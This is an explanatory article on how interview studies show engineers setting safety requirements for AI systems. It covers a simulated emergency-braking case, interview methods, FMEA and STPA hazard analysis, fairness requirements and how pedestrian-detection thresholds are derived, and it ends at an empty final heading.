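# What interview studies of engineers reveal about how AI safety requirements are set

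## What a safety requirement is and how interview studies examine it

A safety requirement is a condition that a system must meet so that a given harm does not happen, or happens rarely enough. For example, a car must recognise a pedestrian in time to brake. Safety requirements are harder to write for machine learning than for ordinary software. A programmer decides what ordinary code does, but a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, and its developers find out much of what it does by testing it. Requirements engineering is the work of finding out, writing down and checking what a system must do. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024), a review of 126 studies on requirements engineering for AI, lists writing requirements down among the most common difficulties.

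In interview studies, researchers ask engineers, safety managers or responsible-AI staff how they decide that a system is safe enough.

### One requirement in five stages

The engineers interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) could not reveal specific target levels because they were confidential, so a research project makes a better example. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator, and published its requirements and the reasons for them in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. When the simulated radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, and a second check doesn't reject the image as too unlike the training data, the car brakes.

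People from all the participating organisations first held a workshop to identify what could go wrong. They settled on two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that isn't one, which they named ghost braking. They judged that ghost braking could kill, and that the driver would have no chance to counteract it. They also fixed the operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speed) in which a driving system has to work. They limited it to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at most 70 km/h, with no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian. The pedestrian had to be upright, so the requirement never covered a person lying in the road.

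Someone then has to set thresholds, the values at which a measured quantity changes a decision. SMIRK has several. The network has to find 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, and may miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. The team took the 93% from a worked example in AMLAS, a guidance document from the University of York, and then checked that their system could reach it. They therefore justified the figure by precedent and feasibility, rather than deriving it from a tolerable number of injuries. Another threshold is better justified. The network must respond once a collision is less than four seconds away. The team took this from an earlier system too, but also calculated braking distances at different speeds to see whether four seconds was enough.

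A 7% miss rate is less alarming than it sounds because it applies to single images, and the camera delivers ten a second. If misses were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 0.07⁵, or roughly two in a million. But a pedestrian half hidden in one image is probably half hidden in the next, so misses aren't independent. The team therefore added a requirement that in 99% of five-image sequences, the network miss the pedestrian at most once.

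Choosing the test involved a good deal of judgement. The network draws a box around each pedestrian it detects. To score a box, the team divided the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover, and counted 0.5 or more as correct. They chose 0.5 after discussing it and looking at pictures. They set aside 208,884 simulated images for the final check and wrote 38 driving scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with objects such as cones and pyramids. The 25 pedestrian scenarios represent 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, angle and other factors, and together include every pairing of two conditions.

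The next step is to decide whether the result is good enough. The rule for deciding is called an acceptance criterion, and it can be a number or a judgement. On its own, the network missed 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but it raised too many false alarms to pass. The second check fixed the false alarms but raised the miss rate to 3.2%, which was still below the 7% ceiling. Among images of partly hidden pedestrians, however, the complete system missed 226 of 1,031, or 22%. The team logged this as a known weakness, but the system still met the requirement because the 7% ceiling applied to all the images together.

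The results of the driving scenarios also depend on how the pass criterion is worded. The car braked in all 25 runs with a pedestrian but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of those, the pedestrian was running towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second before impact. Both runs count as passes because the criterion was that the car starts to brake, but they would have failed a criterion of "no collision". Three of the authors concluded in an online meeting that the tests of the two main requirements had succeeded.

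The last stage is sign-off, the recorded decision by a named person or body that a system may be released. SMIRK does not reach this stage, and its developers warn that nobody should ever put it in a real vehicle. They did produce a document that a signatory would want to read, a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Even for one pedestrian on an empty road, it contains 34 items of evidence and argument. In a company, somebody would have to decide whether 3.2% overall, 22% for half-hidden people and two collisions in 25 runs are good enough for paying customers.

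Language models go through the same stages, but with less clearly defined tests and harms. The test may be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule, or red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its faults before others do. The harm can also be hard to define. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), one developer of a mental-health benchmark said that clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm. The stakes are highest at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

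Researchers interview the people who set safety requirements because published rules often don't give the number. A formal standard is a document, published by a standards body, that sets requirements for a process or product. Conformance means meeting those requirements, which may or may not make the product safe. As Borg and colleagues point out, the car-industry standard they followed requires a safety case but leaves each organisation to argue that its evidence is sufficient. An engineer interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) similarly complained that ISO 26262, the established standard for safety in road vehicles, gives an acceptable number of faults per hour for hardware but no failure rate for software. So the 7%, or the judgement that 7% is good enough, comes from people inside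 the organisation, and unless they have written down their reasons, researchers can learn them only by asking.

### How an interview study works

Because few people have the right experience, researchers in this field recruit people in particular roles rather than at random. They then ask each participant to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, searched LinkedIn for headings such as "responsible AI" in San Francisco, Seattle and New York. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, started with a list of candidates that four of the authors compiled from their own contacts and from conference publications.

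Most studies use semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer works from a guide of prepared questions but may depart from it. Careful teams test the guide first. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) ran two pilot interviews and left them out of the analysis. Li and colleagues print a good example of a guide in their appendix. Interviewers ask participants to describe a specific occasion on which they changed a benchmark, including what triggered the decision, who took part, and how they knew the change had worked. Participants who have never changed one are given an invented scenario about health misinformation. Their answers deserve different weight from accounts of real changes because they are guesses about what the participants would do.

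Interviews last from half an hour to two hours. The interviewers record them if the participant agrees, then transcribe them and remove names. In the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, 22 of 26 participants agreed to be recorded, and the interviewers took notes for the other four. Habibullah and colleagues also gave speakers random labels so that readers cannot match a quotation to a company. This protects the engineers, but it also prevents readers from telling whether five remarks came from five companies or one.

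Researchers then carry out a thematic analysis, in which they label passages of the transcripts and group the labels into recurring themes. Heyn and colleagues, for example, quote an engineer who asked how much of the training data should show darkness, rain or snow, and classified the remark under missing guidelines for data selection. They collected 117 statements on training data and 77 on runtime monitors, the software that watches a model while it operates. The two interviewers first labelled the transcripts separately and compared notes. The other two researchers later matched the statements to the finished themes, so that nobody was just confirming their own first impression.

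Researchers often stop interviewing at saturation, the point at which further interviews yield no new themes. Habibullah and colleagues judged that they had reached it after five of their seven group interviews, because few new labels were turning up. How soon a study reaches saturation depends on who is interviewed, since twenty people in similar jobs will run out of new things to say sooner than twenty people in different jobs.

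Many teams then present their findings to the participants. Habibullah and colleagues did this at a two-and-a-half-hour workshop of about twenty people, many of them interviewees. This step catches misunderstandings, but not mistaken beliefs that everyone present shares.

### What interviews can and cannot show

Interviews are good for learning why engineers make particular decisions. When asked why his team treated a model as a black box, one engineer in the study by Heyn and colleagues said that a supplier had built the model and wouldn't share the details; he didn't mention the mathematics of neural networks. A test report would be unlikely to record that reason. Interviews also reveal unwritten rules and negotiations, such as those between a team that supplies data and the team that has to use it. Four of the ten interviewees in the same study described a lack of guidelines for choosing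 training data, and Heyn and colleagues suggest that undocumented habit often fills the gap.

Government offices also have unwritten rules. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) studies the people who build AI for Brazil's national participation platform, where citizens submit and vote on policy proposals. Officially, the requesting body requests work from them through an agreed work plan. The study found that the delivery team also proposed AI projects itself and got them endorsed outside the plan.

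Interviews alone cannot establish how common these practices are. Habibullah and colleagues report that 63% of participants discussed operational design domains. This figure counts the people who raised the subject in conversation, 12 of 19 participants chosen for their expertise from five companies, so it should not be read as a share of the industry. Interviews also cannot establish that a product is safe, because the researcher doesn't see the car and hears about the tests from someone who may want to appear competent. Both questions need triangulation, which means checking a finding against a different kind of evidence, such as a survey for how common a practice is, or test records and accident data for safety.

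Eight studies together cover most of the people who set, test or argue over these requirements. One of them, *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), includes product staff who have to choose between AI models, so it comes close to covering the teams that build on language models.

| Study | People | Number | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habibullah and colleagues | Automotive engineers, product owners, safety and compliance staff | 19, in seven group interviews | Sweden | Dec 2021–Apr 2022 |
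| Heyn and colleagues | Automotive and telecoms engineers, a safety manager, two academics | 10 | Five companies, from a Swedish firm to multinationals | Undated; published 2023 |
| Saeeda and Abraham | Automotive engineers and managers (13), researchers (3) | 16 | Swedish automotive industry | Mar–June 2025 |
| Rismani and colleagues | Responsible-AI practitioners | 30 | Mostly North America | June–Aug 2022 |
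| Ahlawat and colleagues | AI ethics staff, with red teaming among the eligible work | 26 | United States | Feb–July 2023 |
| Hardy and colleagues | Benchmark users in research, policy and product teams | 19 | United States | Sept 2024 |
| Li and colleagues | Developers of safety benchmarks | 5 | Online | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 |
| *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* | Public-sector AI and product teams | One platform | Brazil | Published 2026 |

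Red teamers have no separate row in the table, but two of the studies include red teaming. Ahlawat and colleagues counted it as ethics work when they recruited participants, and industry participants in the study by Li and colleagues described using it. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) reports on the same group interviews as Habibullah and colleagues, so agreement between those two papers is not independent confirmation.

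When the interviews took place matters as much as how many there were. Both sets of responsible-AI interviews were over by July 2023, so they describe how companies worked then. The automotive interviews date from 2021–22, but there is a later study, in which Saeeda and Abraham found in 2025 that written requirements and acceptance criteria were falling behind as teams retrained models and changed sensors. On benchmarks, the interviews by Li and colleagues are more than a year newer than those by Hardy and colleagues, but Li and colleagues conducted only five.

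## How teams decide which harms need a requirement

The team that built the simulated braking system could settle on two hazards in a workshop, because the system had one job on one kind of road. A chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants can do harm in many more ways. In three studies, researchers asked practitioners how they decide which of these harms need a requirement.

### How responsible-AI staff looked for harms in 2022

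When Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners in the summer of 2022, participants from four of the six companies said their company had a formal ethics review team or programme. Practitioners differed on what such a review should look for. Some started from damage to users or marginalised groups, some from breaches of the company's published AI principles, and a few from human rights. One product manager said that sociologists thought in terms of harms and engineers in terms of failures.

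Practitioners usually began by mapping harms, alone or in a mixed group. They read about related technologies, imagined best and worst cases, and worked through lists of questions that colleagues had written. Many wanted to involve people from affected communities, but could do so only when they had time and money. Engineers then ran tests, and one described those for social risks as "bespoke for every project". After launch, practitioners had no rigorous way to find harms they had missed, so they relied on users, journalists and outside auditors to report them.

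The teams also had no clear rule for which harms to deal with first. Some fixes would take months or years, and in practice the order depended on the product team's resources and priorities. One programme manager described teams trying to do the work without guidance, worrying about what was "fair enough" and whether they would be liable if they got it wrong.

### Two methods from safety engineering

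In the second half of each interview, Rismani and colleagues introduced two methods that engineers in fields such as spaceflight and nuclear power use to find hazards early. To illustrate both, suppose a program scores job applications and passes the best 20 to a recruiter.

The older method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list what each part of a system has to do. Here, that means reading an application, scoring it and forwarding the top 20. For each function, they write down how it could go wrong, what the effect would be, what would cause it and how anyone would notice. They then score the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the difficulty of detection, each from 1 to 10. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and address the failures with the highest numbers first. The scores below are for illustration only.

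| What goes wrong | Effect | Cause | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program scores women below equally qualified men | Women lose interviews | Most past hires in the training data were men | 8 | 7 | 6 | 336 |
| The program can't read a scanned application | The applicant gets no score | The text-recognition software is poor | 5 | 6 | 2 | 60 |
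| The program sends medical details to another employer | Applicants lose their privacy for good | A rare software fault | 10 | 1 | 5 | 50 |

Multiplying the scores can put a severe harm low on the list. In the table, the privacy leak has the highest possible severity but comes last, so a team that worked strictly down the list would fix scanned applications first. It is safer to check the severity column separately as well. Rismani and colleagues also print the detection scale the other way round, with 10 for the failures most likely to be noticed, which would give higher risk numbers to failures that are easy to spot.

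System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is newer, and engineers who use it start from the losses they want to prevent. It has four steps:

1. Name the people affected and what they could lose. In the example, qualified applicants could lose a job, and the company could break discrimination law.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions and what information comes back. The recruiter sets the program's criteria, and the program rejects or passes on each application. The recruiter then learns how good the chosen applicants are, but learns nothing about the others.
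3. Go through each control action and look for ways in which it could be unsafe: someone fails to take it, takes it when they shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or carries on too long. For example, the program might reject a qualified applicant, or reject one whose documents are still on their way.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. If the program rejects good applicants, the recruiter never sees them and has no reason to correct the criteria, so the error can continue for years.

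The fourth step could lead the team to require that a recruiter read a random sample of rejected applications every week. The team might have missed this with FMEA, because the harm can occur without any part breaking, even if the scoring model meets its accuracy target. But STPA doesn't involve scoring the unsafe actions, so the team still has to decide which ones matter most.

Participants thought both methods would give their work a structure it lacked, but these were first impressions from people who weren't experts in safety engineering. They had about five minutes of explanation and ten of discussion for each method, and they ran out of time to comment properly on the fourth step of STPA. The interviews therefore can't show that either method would have found more harms than the participants' own brainstorming.

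Their doubts about individual steps are more informative. Participants could easily name failures, such as a chatbot that gives worse answers to people from poorer postcodes, but didn't trust themselves to name them all. They asked whether to score losses to the company, its users or society. One research scientist said that for some future risks nobody knows whether the likelihood is 10% or 90%, which would leave an FMEA score with little meaning. Participants liked that STPA begins with people and their losses, but an ethicist warned that its diagram would replace social life with inadequate proxies. They also wondered how either method would work for a large language model, which has no single use to analyse.

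Participants expected companies to resist both methods because product teams earned credit for launches, which a careful analysis can delay. One product manager thought that companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" and change what they rewarded. STPA looked harder to introduce because it requires more teams to cooperate and because people were used to tracing one cause to one effect. Another participant had found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system, which STPA's second step requires. Participants wanted evidence that STPA worked before they invested in it.

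A company that adopted both methods would still have to decide separately whether to build the product at all. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. A hazard analysis might make the software slightly safer, but it wouldn't address the objection to automating the classification.

### What developers who reuse models worry about

Many teams now build products on models that someone else has trained. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) examines which harms these downstream developers consider. The researchers interviewed 18 developers and analysed 16 of the interviews, which are undated. They then surveyed 86 people with experience of building AI-based software. They also classified 874 incidents downloaded in January 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm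 or near-harm from AI systems.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in the survey (out of 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Content of the data used to adapt the model | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
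| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Content of the original training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Storage and handling of data | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |

An incident can fall under several headings, so the last column adds up to more than 100%. The survey averages barely differ, all lying between 4.21 and 4.56. Respondents rated each concern separately, and few people would call a leak of private data unimportant. Asking them to divide a fixed budget among the eight concerns would have revealed more about which harms get a requirement.

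The incidents differ much more. Almost a third involve unintended use, such as an automated personnel system that dismissed employees without any human check. Yet only six interviewees raised it, and it had the lowest score in the survey. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay it too little attention. They may be right, but the comparison is rough because the interviewees didn't build the systems in the database. A fifth of the incidents involved safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, but only two of the 16 interviewees worked on such systems. The database also depends on what people outside a company can notice. If a model leaks private data and nobody finds out, there is no report, so the 2.1% isn't evidence that leaks are rare.

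Together, the three sources are still more informative than the interviews alone. The interviews supplied the concerns and the reasons for them, the survey showed that developers beyond the original 16 recognised them, and the incidents showed which failures had reached the public. None of the three can reveal harms that the interviewers excluded. When a participant brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence, the interviewer steered the conversation back to direct technical failures.

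The gap between the interviewees' awareness and their practice was widest at the start of a project, when they prepared the work and picked a model. Only five of the 16 had looked into the model's known risks, three had examined the contents of datasets, and three had worked out which users might be especially vulnerable. By comparison, 14 tested for failures during development. FMEA and STPA would be most useful at the start of a project. The evidence for this gap comes only from the interviews, because Gao and colleagues limited the survey to practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which excluded these three.

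Half of the interviewees trusted the supplier of the model or service to have dealt with such risks. One said that people who choose a model from Meta don't feel they need to think much about ethics. But a supplier can't identify all the harms, because it can't know every product that developers will build on its model. Developers also complained that suppliers documented their models poorly, which makes the early checks harder for those who want to do them.

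Only seven of the 16 monitored the model's inputs and outputs after release. In the survey, collecting users' reports of failures was the least common practice, and about 13% of respondents never did it. These developers would have trouble finding out about unintended use, because it mostly happens after release.

### How a fairness concern becomes a requirement

Bias was among the harms that developers raised most often, but turning that concern into a testable requirement takes much more work. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) examined this step through interviews with 26 practitioners whose projects had taken place in 23 countries. The participants included engineers, researchers and managers with six months' to 18 years' experience, but the study can't compare countries because it had only about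 one participant for each.

The step is difficult because fairness can be defined in more than one way. Suppose a lender must treat loan applicants fairly whatever their sex, and 100 men and 100 women apply, of whom 60 men and 40 women would repay. A lender with a model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those 60 men and 40 women. Its decisions would satisfy equalised odds, which requires that men and women who would repay have the same chance of approval, and that men and women who wouldn't repay also have the same chance as each other. They would fail demographic parity, which requires the lender to approve the same proportion of each group. To approve 50 of each, the lender would have to refuse ten men who would repay and accept ten women who wouldn't. Someone therefore has to choose a definition before engineers can set a threshold or pick a test.

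Ten of the 26 participants derived requirements from the data. They noticed an imbalance, measured it, considered remedies such as resampling, and then wrote what the model should do. One participant's team wrote a requirement that the model "shall consistently predict the traffic level across all road types". That is clearer than a general promise of fairness, but a tester would still need to know how much variation "consistently" allows.

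Three participants described a more formal process. A data science manager's team included fairness in its planning templates and broke down results by gender, age and region. The other two relied on stakeholders or experts. One of them met with the finance department and excluded "special abilities" from the information the model could use. A requirement like this is easy to check, but it may not remove the bias, because other information in the data can be a close substitute for what the team left out.

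Teams never wrote down many of their requirements. Eleven participants kept them on shared platforms such as Jira or Google Docs, but ten said their organisations had no official documentation of them. One said that everything went through internal meetings, which would leave a new engineer or an outside auditor with nothing to test against.

Some participants didn't have a clear idea of fairness to begin with. One thought a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%, although a model can reach 80% overall while failing badly for a small group. The interviewers gave participants who were unfamiliar with the term a definition and an example, and their answers then improved. This was sensible for the interview, but it means the study probably overstates how well these participants would have handled fairness at work.

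Boufaied and colleagues found that teams often put fairness behind model performance, deadlines and unfinished features. Poor data could also lead teams to neglect fairness without anyone deciding to. Twelve participants described data problems, such as too few examples of some groups or restricted access to bank records. One data scientist's team had so few customers with incomes above ten million dollars that it treated them as outliers. Wealthy customers may not need much protection, but a team that treated a small ethnic minority the same way could not test whether its model worked for that group.

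### What decides whether a harm gets a requirement

All three studies suggest that which harms get a requirement depends on who takes part in the decision. One of the research scientists in the 2022 interviews called this dependence one of the biggest challenges in assessing risk, and an AI ethicist said that the team was "imposing an American lens". Outside experts could help, but a product manager pointed out that finding and briefing them takes time. More encouragingly, a developer interviewed by Gao and colleagues said their team was building speech recognition for children in rural areas and worked with local organisations to record the children's accents. These are all participants' accounts of their own work. A stronger test would give the same system to groups with different members and compare the harms they list.

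There is also some evidence that teams favour harms that are easier to measure. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, respondents tested more often for bad model behaviour (3.22 on a four-point scale) than for misuse (2.94). A developer can check a model's output before release, whereas misuse depends on what users later do. But the gap is modest, and developers may test less for misuse because they regard it as the user's responsibility. The responsible-AI practitioners said in 2022 that their tests couldn't capture diffuse, long-term harms. It is reasonable to guess that such harms get fewer requirements, but none of these studies counted the requirements for each type of harm.

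The law settles some cases. One downstream developer consulted the legal or compliance team about customer data and said that if they refused, "I just stop". Two participants in the fairness study took requirements from regulations and recorded them in documents for ethics approval. Rules can also leave the decision to the engineer. Another developer had to avoid any "untrusted third-party library", but the policy didn't make clear what that meant. In a survey, 79% of respondents agreed that interpreting such policies was a challenge. None of the researchers compared similar teams under different laws, so the studies don't show how many requirements exist only because of the law.

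The evidence that past incidents lead teams to set requirements is only suggestive. Responsible-AI staff read about the known effects of related technologies, and one downstream developer admitted that he had dealt with the problems he could see but not with ones he wasn't expecting. Both accounts fit the idea that a harm gets a requirement once it has happened to somebody. But Gao and colleagues, not the developers, compared the list of concerns with the incident database. The database held 270 incidents of unintended use, yet unintended use wasn't a leading concern among the people they interviewed.

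## How engineers set numerical thresholds for driving systems

A carmaker that sets a requirement for detecting pedestrians must also decide how often the system may miss one. In theory, engineers set a limit for the whole vehicle and divide it up until every sensor, model and dataset has its own threshold. Interviewees could often do this for the vehicle's main functions, but they had much more trouble with the machine-learning parts, and most of all with the data.

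### Targets for the whole vehicle

A common target, which engineers call a positive risk balance, is for an automated car to be safer than a human driver. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping and the European Union's rules for automated vehicles both use human driving as their baseline.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that a carmaker comparing its car with human drivers could count only deaths or also injuries, and could include all drivers or only unimpaired ones. The carmaker also needs figures for the kinds of roads its car will use, because a car that drives only in cities shouldn't get credit for beating a national average that includes motorways. The EU rules tie the comparison to the operational design domain, but the UN regulation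 doesn't.

An average can also hide a shift in risk from one group to another. A system that saved many car occupants but killed a few more pedestrians could still cause fewer deaths overall than human drivers. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes separate criteria for overall risk and for individual scenarios, which could reveal such a shift. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how engineers can estimate overall risk from the scenarios. For each scenario, they multiply how often it occurs by the probability of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then add up the results.

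Engineers also use two older criteria. The first, as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), requires reducing risk until further measures would be unreasonable. ALARP produces a number only after someone has studied what further measures could achieve. The second, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good as existing ones.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) shows how engineers can turn such a criterion into a number, using an example from ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. In the example, an emergency-braking system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers calculate the limit by dividing the total distance driven in a year by the number of these collisions. The limit is strict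 in that most needless braking won't cause a crash, but lenient in that it assumes the system prevents every rear-end collision, which no such system does.

The engineers whom Habibullah and colleagues interviewed in 2021–22 kept their real targets confidential, but one gave the example of a car that should hit an object no more than once in a billion hours. No company could test that directly, because showing it with 95% confidence would require about three billion hours of driving without a collision, which would take 1,000 cars some 340 years of driving day and night.

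Koopman and Wagner argued in 2020 that only large-scale use can show that a car is safer than a human driver, but a company wants to know this before it allows large-scale use. They proposed releasing a car on a reasonable expectation of safety, backed by sound engineering, and then monitoring near misses closely. The problem remained in 2025, when Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing road testing and found none that could fully replace it.

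### From a collision budget to a sensor

Engineers therefore try to divide the target into parts they can test. The engineer who mentioned a billion hours described drawing up an architecture that could meet the target, then breaking it down "into smaller and smaller pieces".

The following example uses invented figures. A carmaker decides to allow at most one collision with an undetected pedestrian per 100 million km. It estimates that a car has to brake for a pedestrian in its path once per 1,000 km. That is 100,000 times in 100 million km, so the car may fail to detect at most one in 100,000 of these pedestrians.

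The allowed miss rate depends partly on where people will drive the car. In a city with a critical encounter every 100 km, the same collision budget would allow only one miss in a million. An interviewee quoted in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, which draws on the same group interviews, said that collecting the right data requires knowing where customers will use the function. Another described repeatedly restricting the operational design domain until the remaining hazards were acceptable. So a team that can't meet a threshold may be able to change the driving conditions instead, for example by excluding night driving or, as one participant did, lowering the speed.

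The other assumption is that every miss ends in a collision. If in nine cases out of ten the pedestrian jumped clear or the driver braked, the car could miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and stay within budget. Betschinske and colleagues describe this kind of adjustment but warn that the probabilities may depend on the system, because drivers who trust the car, for example, may brake less often.

Some customers skip the calculation. One supplier's engineer said that customers' requirements usually amounted to "I should never miss a single pedestrian, ever". No test can confirm a miss rate of zero, so he broke the demand down until he had something feasible for each component, and the supplier ended up choosing the actual threshold.

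### Why two sensors may not be enough

A limit of one miss in 100,000 is hard to meet with a single camera. An interviewee in the study by Habibullah and colleagues said his team used several sensors and algorithms in parallel, so it was "very unlikely that all of them would miss this pedestrian". The team could therefore set reasonable requirements for each sensor and algorithm.

In the invented example, the car has a camera and a radar, and brakes if either detects the pedestrian. If the two sensors fail independently and equally often, each can be allowed to miss 1 in 316 pedestrians, because 1/316 × 1/316 is about 1/100,000. But some situations can make both fail, such as when a parked van hides a child. If the radar misses one in ten of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the camera can be allowed to miss only 1 in 10,000.

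| | Camera and radar fail independently | Radar misses one in ten of the camera's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians that both may miss | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Pedestrians that the camera may miss | 1 in 316 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Encounters needed to show this for the camera, with no misses | About 950 | About 30,000 |
| Driving needed, at one encounter per 1,000 km | 950,000 km | 30 million km |

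The encounter figures come from a formula that Betschinske and colleagues take from ISO 21448. If a camera misses a proportion *p* of pedestrians, the probability that it misses none in *n* independent encounters is about e^(−*pn*). For 95% confidence, a camera with a miss rate just above the acceptable limit must have at most a 5% chance of passing the test with no misses, which requires *n* = −ln(0.05)/*p*, or roughly 3/*p*, encounters.

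Good cameras can also fail the test. A camera that misses exactly 1 in 316 pedestrians would fail 95% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to miss only about 1 in 9,000. If it misses one pedestrian, the engineers can't keep testing until the average looks better, because that would give a poor camera extra chances to pass. They could plan from the start to allow one miss, but would then need about 1,500 encounters.

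Testing whether the sensors really fail independently is harder still. Engineers need encounters that the camera missed to find out how often the radar misses them too. To show with 95% confidence that the radar misses no more than one in ten of these, they would need about 30, and the radar would have to catch every one. If the camera misses 1 in 10,000 encounters, collecting those 30 would take about 300,000 encounters, as many as testing the two sensors together. Engineers would have to stage difficult encounters, reuse recordings or argue from the design that the sensors have no common weakness. The saving in the table therefore depends mostly on how good that argument is.

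*Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, is a longer account of the same interviews. Participants recommended using different methods, and ideally different datasets, for the parallel algorithms. This makes sense because two models trained on the same images may fail on the same unusual pedestrian. One participant also said that extra sensors and computers would eventually cost the customer too much and drain the car's battery.

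Two sensors can also make the car brake needlessly. If it brakes whenever either one reports a pedestrian, it acts on the false alarms of both. Requiring the sensors to agree would reduce false alarms, but the car would then miss a pedestrian whenever either sensor did, or about 1 in 158 if they fail independently. One interviewee asked whether it would be good enough to find every pedestrian if only half the detections were real. The team can't answer that by counting missed pedestrians. It needs a separate limit for needless braking, and someone has to weigh the danger of braking needlessly against the danger of missing a pedestrian.

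### Thresholds for monitors

Some teams add a runtime monitor to reject results that look unreliable, and the monitor also needs a threshold. Heyn and colleagues interviewed ten people for a 2023 study, and five had trouble defining the measures or limits for such checks. Many models attach a confidence score to each detection, but a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that nine such detections in ten are correct. A functional safety manager said his colleagues considered confidence very important, then asked what could actually go wrong. Heyn and colleagues recommended that teams first establish how the score relates to real errors.

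A monitor can also reject correct detections. One interviewee said his team's second check reduced the share of objects detected correctly, as the one in the simulated braking system did. In the invented example, if the monitor wrongly rejected even 1% of the camera's correct detections, that alone would be about three times the allowance of 1 in 316. The team has to apply the threshold to the camera and monitor together, as another interviewee argued when he objected to moving responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor.

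Researchers have since proposed more precise limits. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on laser scanners, sets a maximum for the share of accepted detections that are wrong. It also describes a statistical test of whether a limit that holds under one condition holds under another, since a score that is reliable in sunshine may not be reliable in fog.

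### From the camera to the data

Engineers score detection models on images, so they have to turn the limit per encounter into a limit per image. Suppose the camera takes five images in time to detect the pedestrian, and the system fails only if the model misses the pedestrian in all five. If the misses were independent, the model could miss pedestrians in 32% of images and still meet the limit of 1 in 316 encounters, because 0.316⁵ is about 1 in 316. If a pedestrian who is hidden in one image stays hidden in all of them, the model can miss pedestrians in only 0.32% of images. The same collision budget can therefore lead to thresholds that differ by a factor of 100.

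This helps explain why interviewees struggled to say what counted as accurate enough. One asked whether recognising 99% of objects would do. Nobody can answer that without knowing which errors occur together and which lead to a collision. Another participant said his team could use classical methods for other parts of the system, but found them hard to apply to the machine-learning "black box". The problem extends beyond companies in Sweden. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) reviews research on connecting model performance to system safety, and notes that even aviation's minimum performance standards, which set requirements for particular functions, don't consider machine learning.

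Engineers next have to translate requirements for the model into requirements for its annotations, the labels that people add to images to show where the pedestrians are. One interviewee in the study by Habibullah and colleagues could work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precise the annotations had to be, because that depended on how the software worked. He had to pass his requirements to the developers, who worked out what they needed from the data. He said things easily got lost in so many translations.

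Engineers setting thresholds get little help from assuming that changes in quality have proportional effects on performance. An interviewee who worked on image quality could set measurable limits for sharpness, but found that the model's performance didn't rise or fall in proportion to them. Another warned that if something is slightly off, the whole system may degrade completely.

Poor annotations also affect the test itself. Suppose annotators overlooked the pedestrian in 1% of the 950 test encounters. Nine or ten pedestrians would be missing from the record. If the camera missed them too, the engineers would not know, so the camera could miss several pedestrians and still pass a test that allows no misses.

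Demanding more precise labels may not solve the main problem, because several participants in the 2021–22 interviews worried more about inconsistency. One said that hundreds of annotators had interpreted the instructions differently, so the same type of object was labelled differently from one image to the next. His team found this a bigger problem than boxes that were a few pixels out. Participants also said that the cost of annotation rose exponentially with quality but only in proportion to quantity. They gave no figures, but if they were right, a carmaker that asks for perfect labels may have to accept far fewer of them.

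### How much variety is enough

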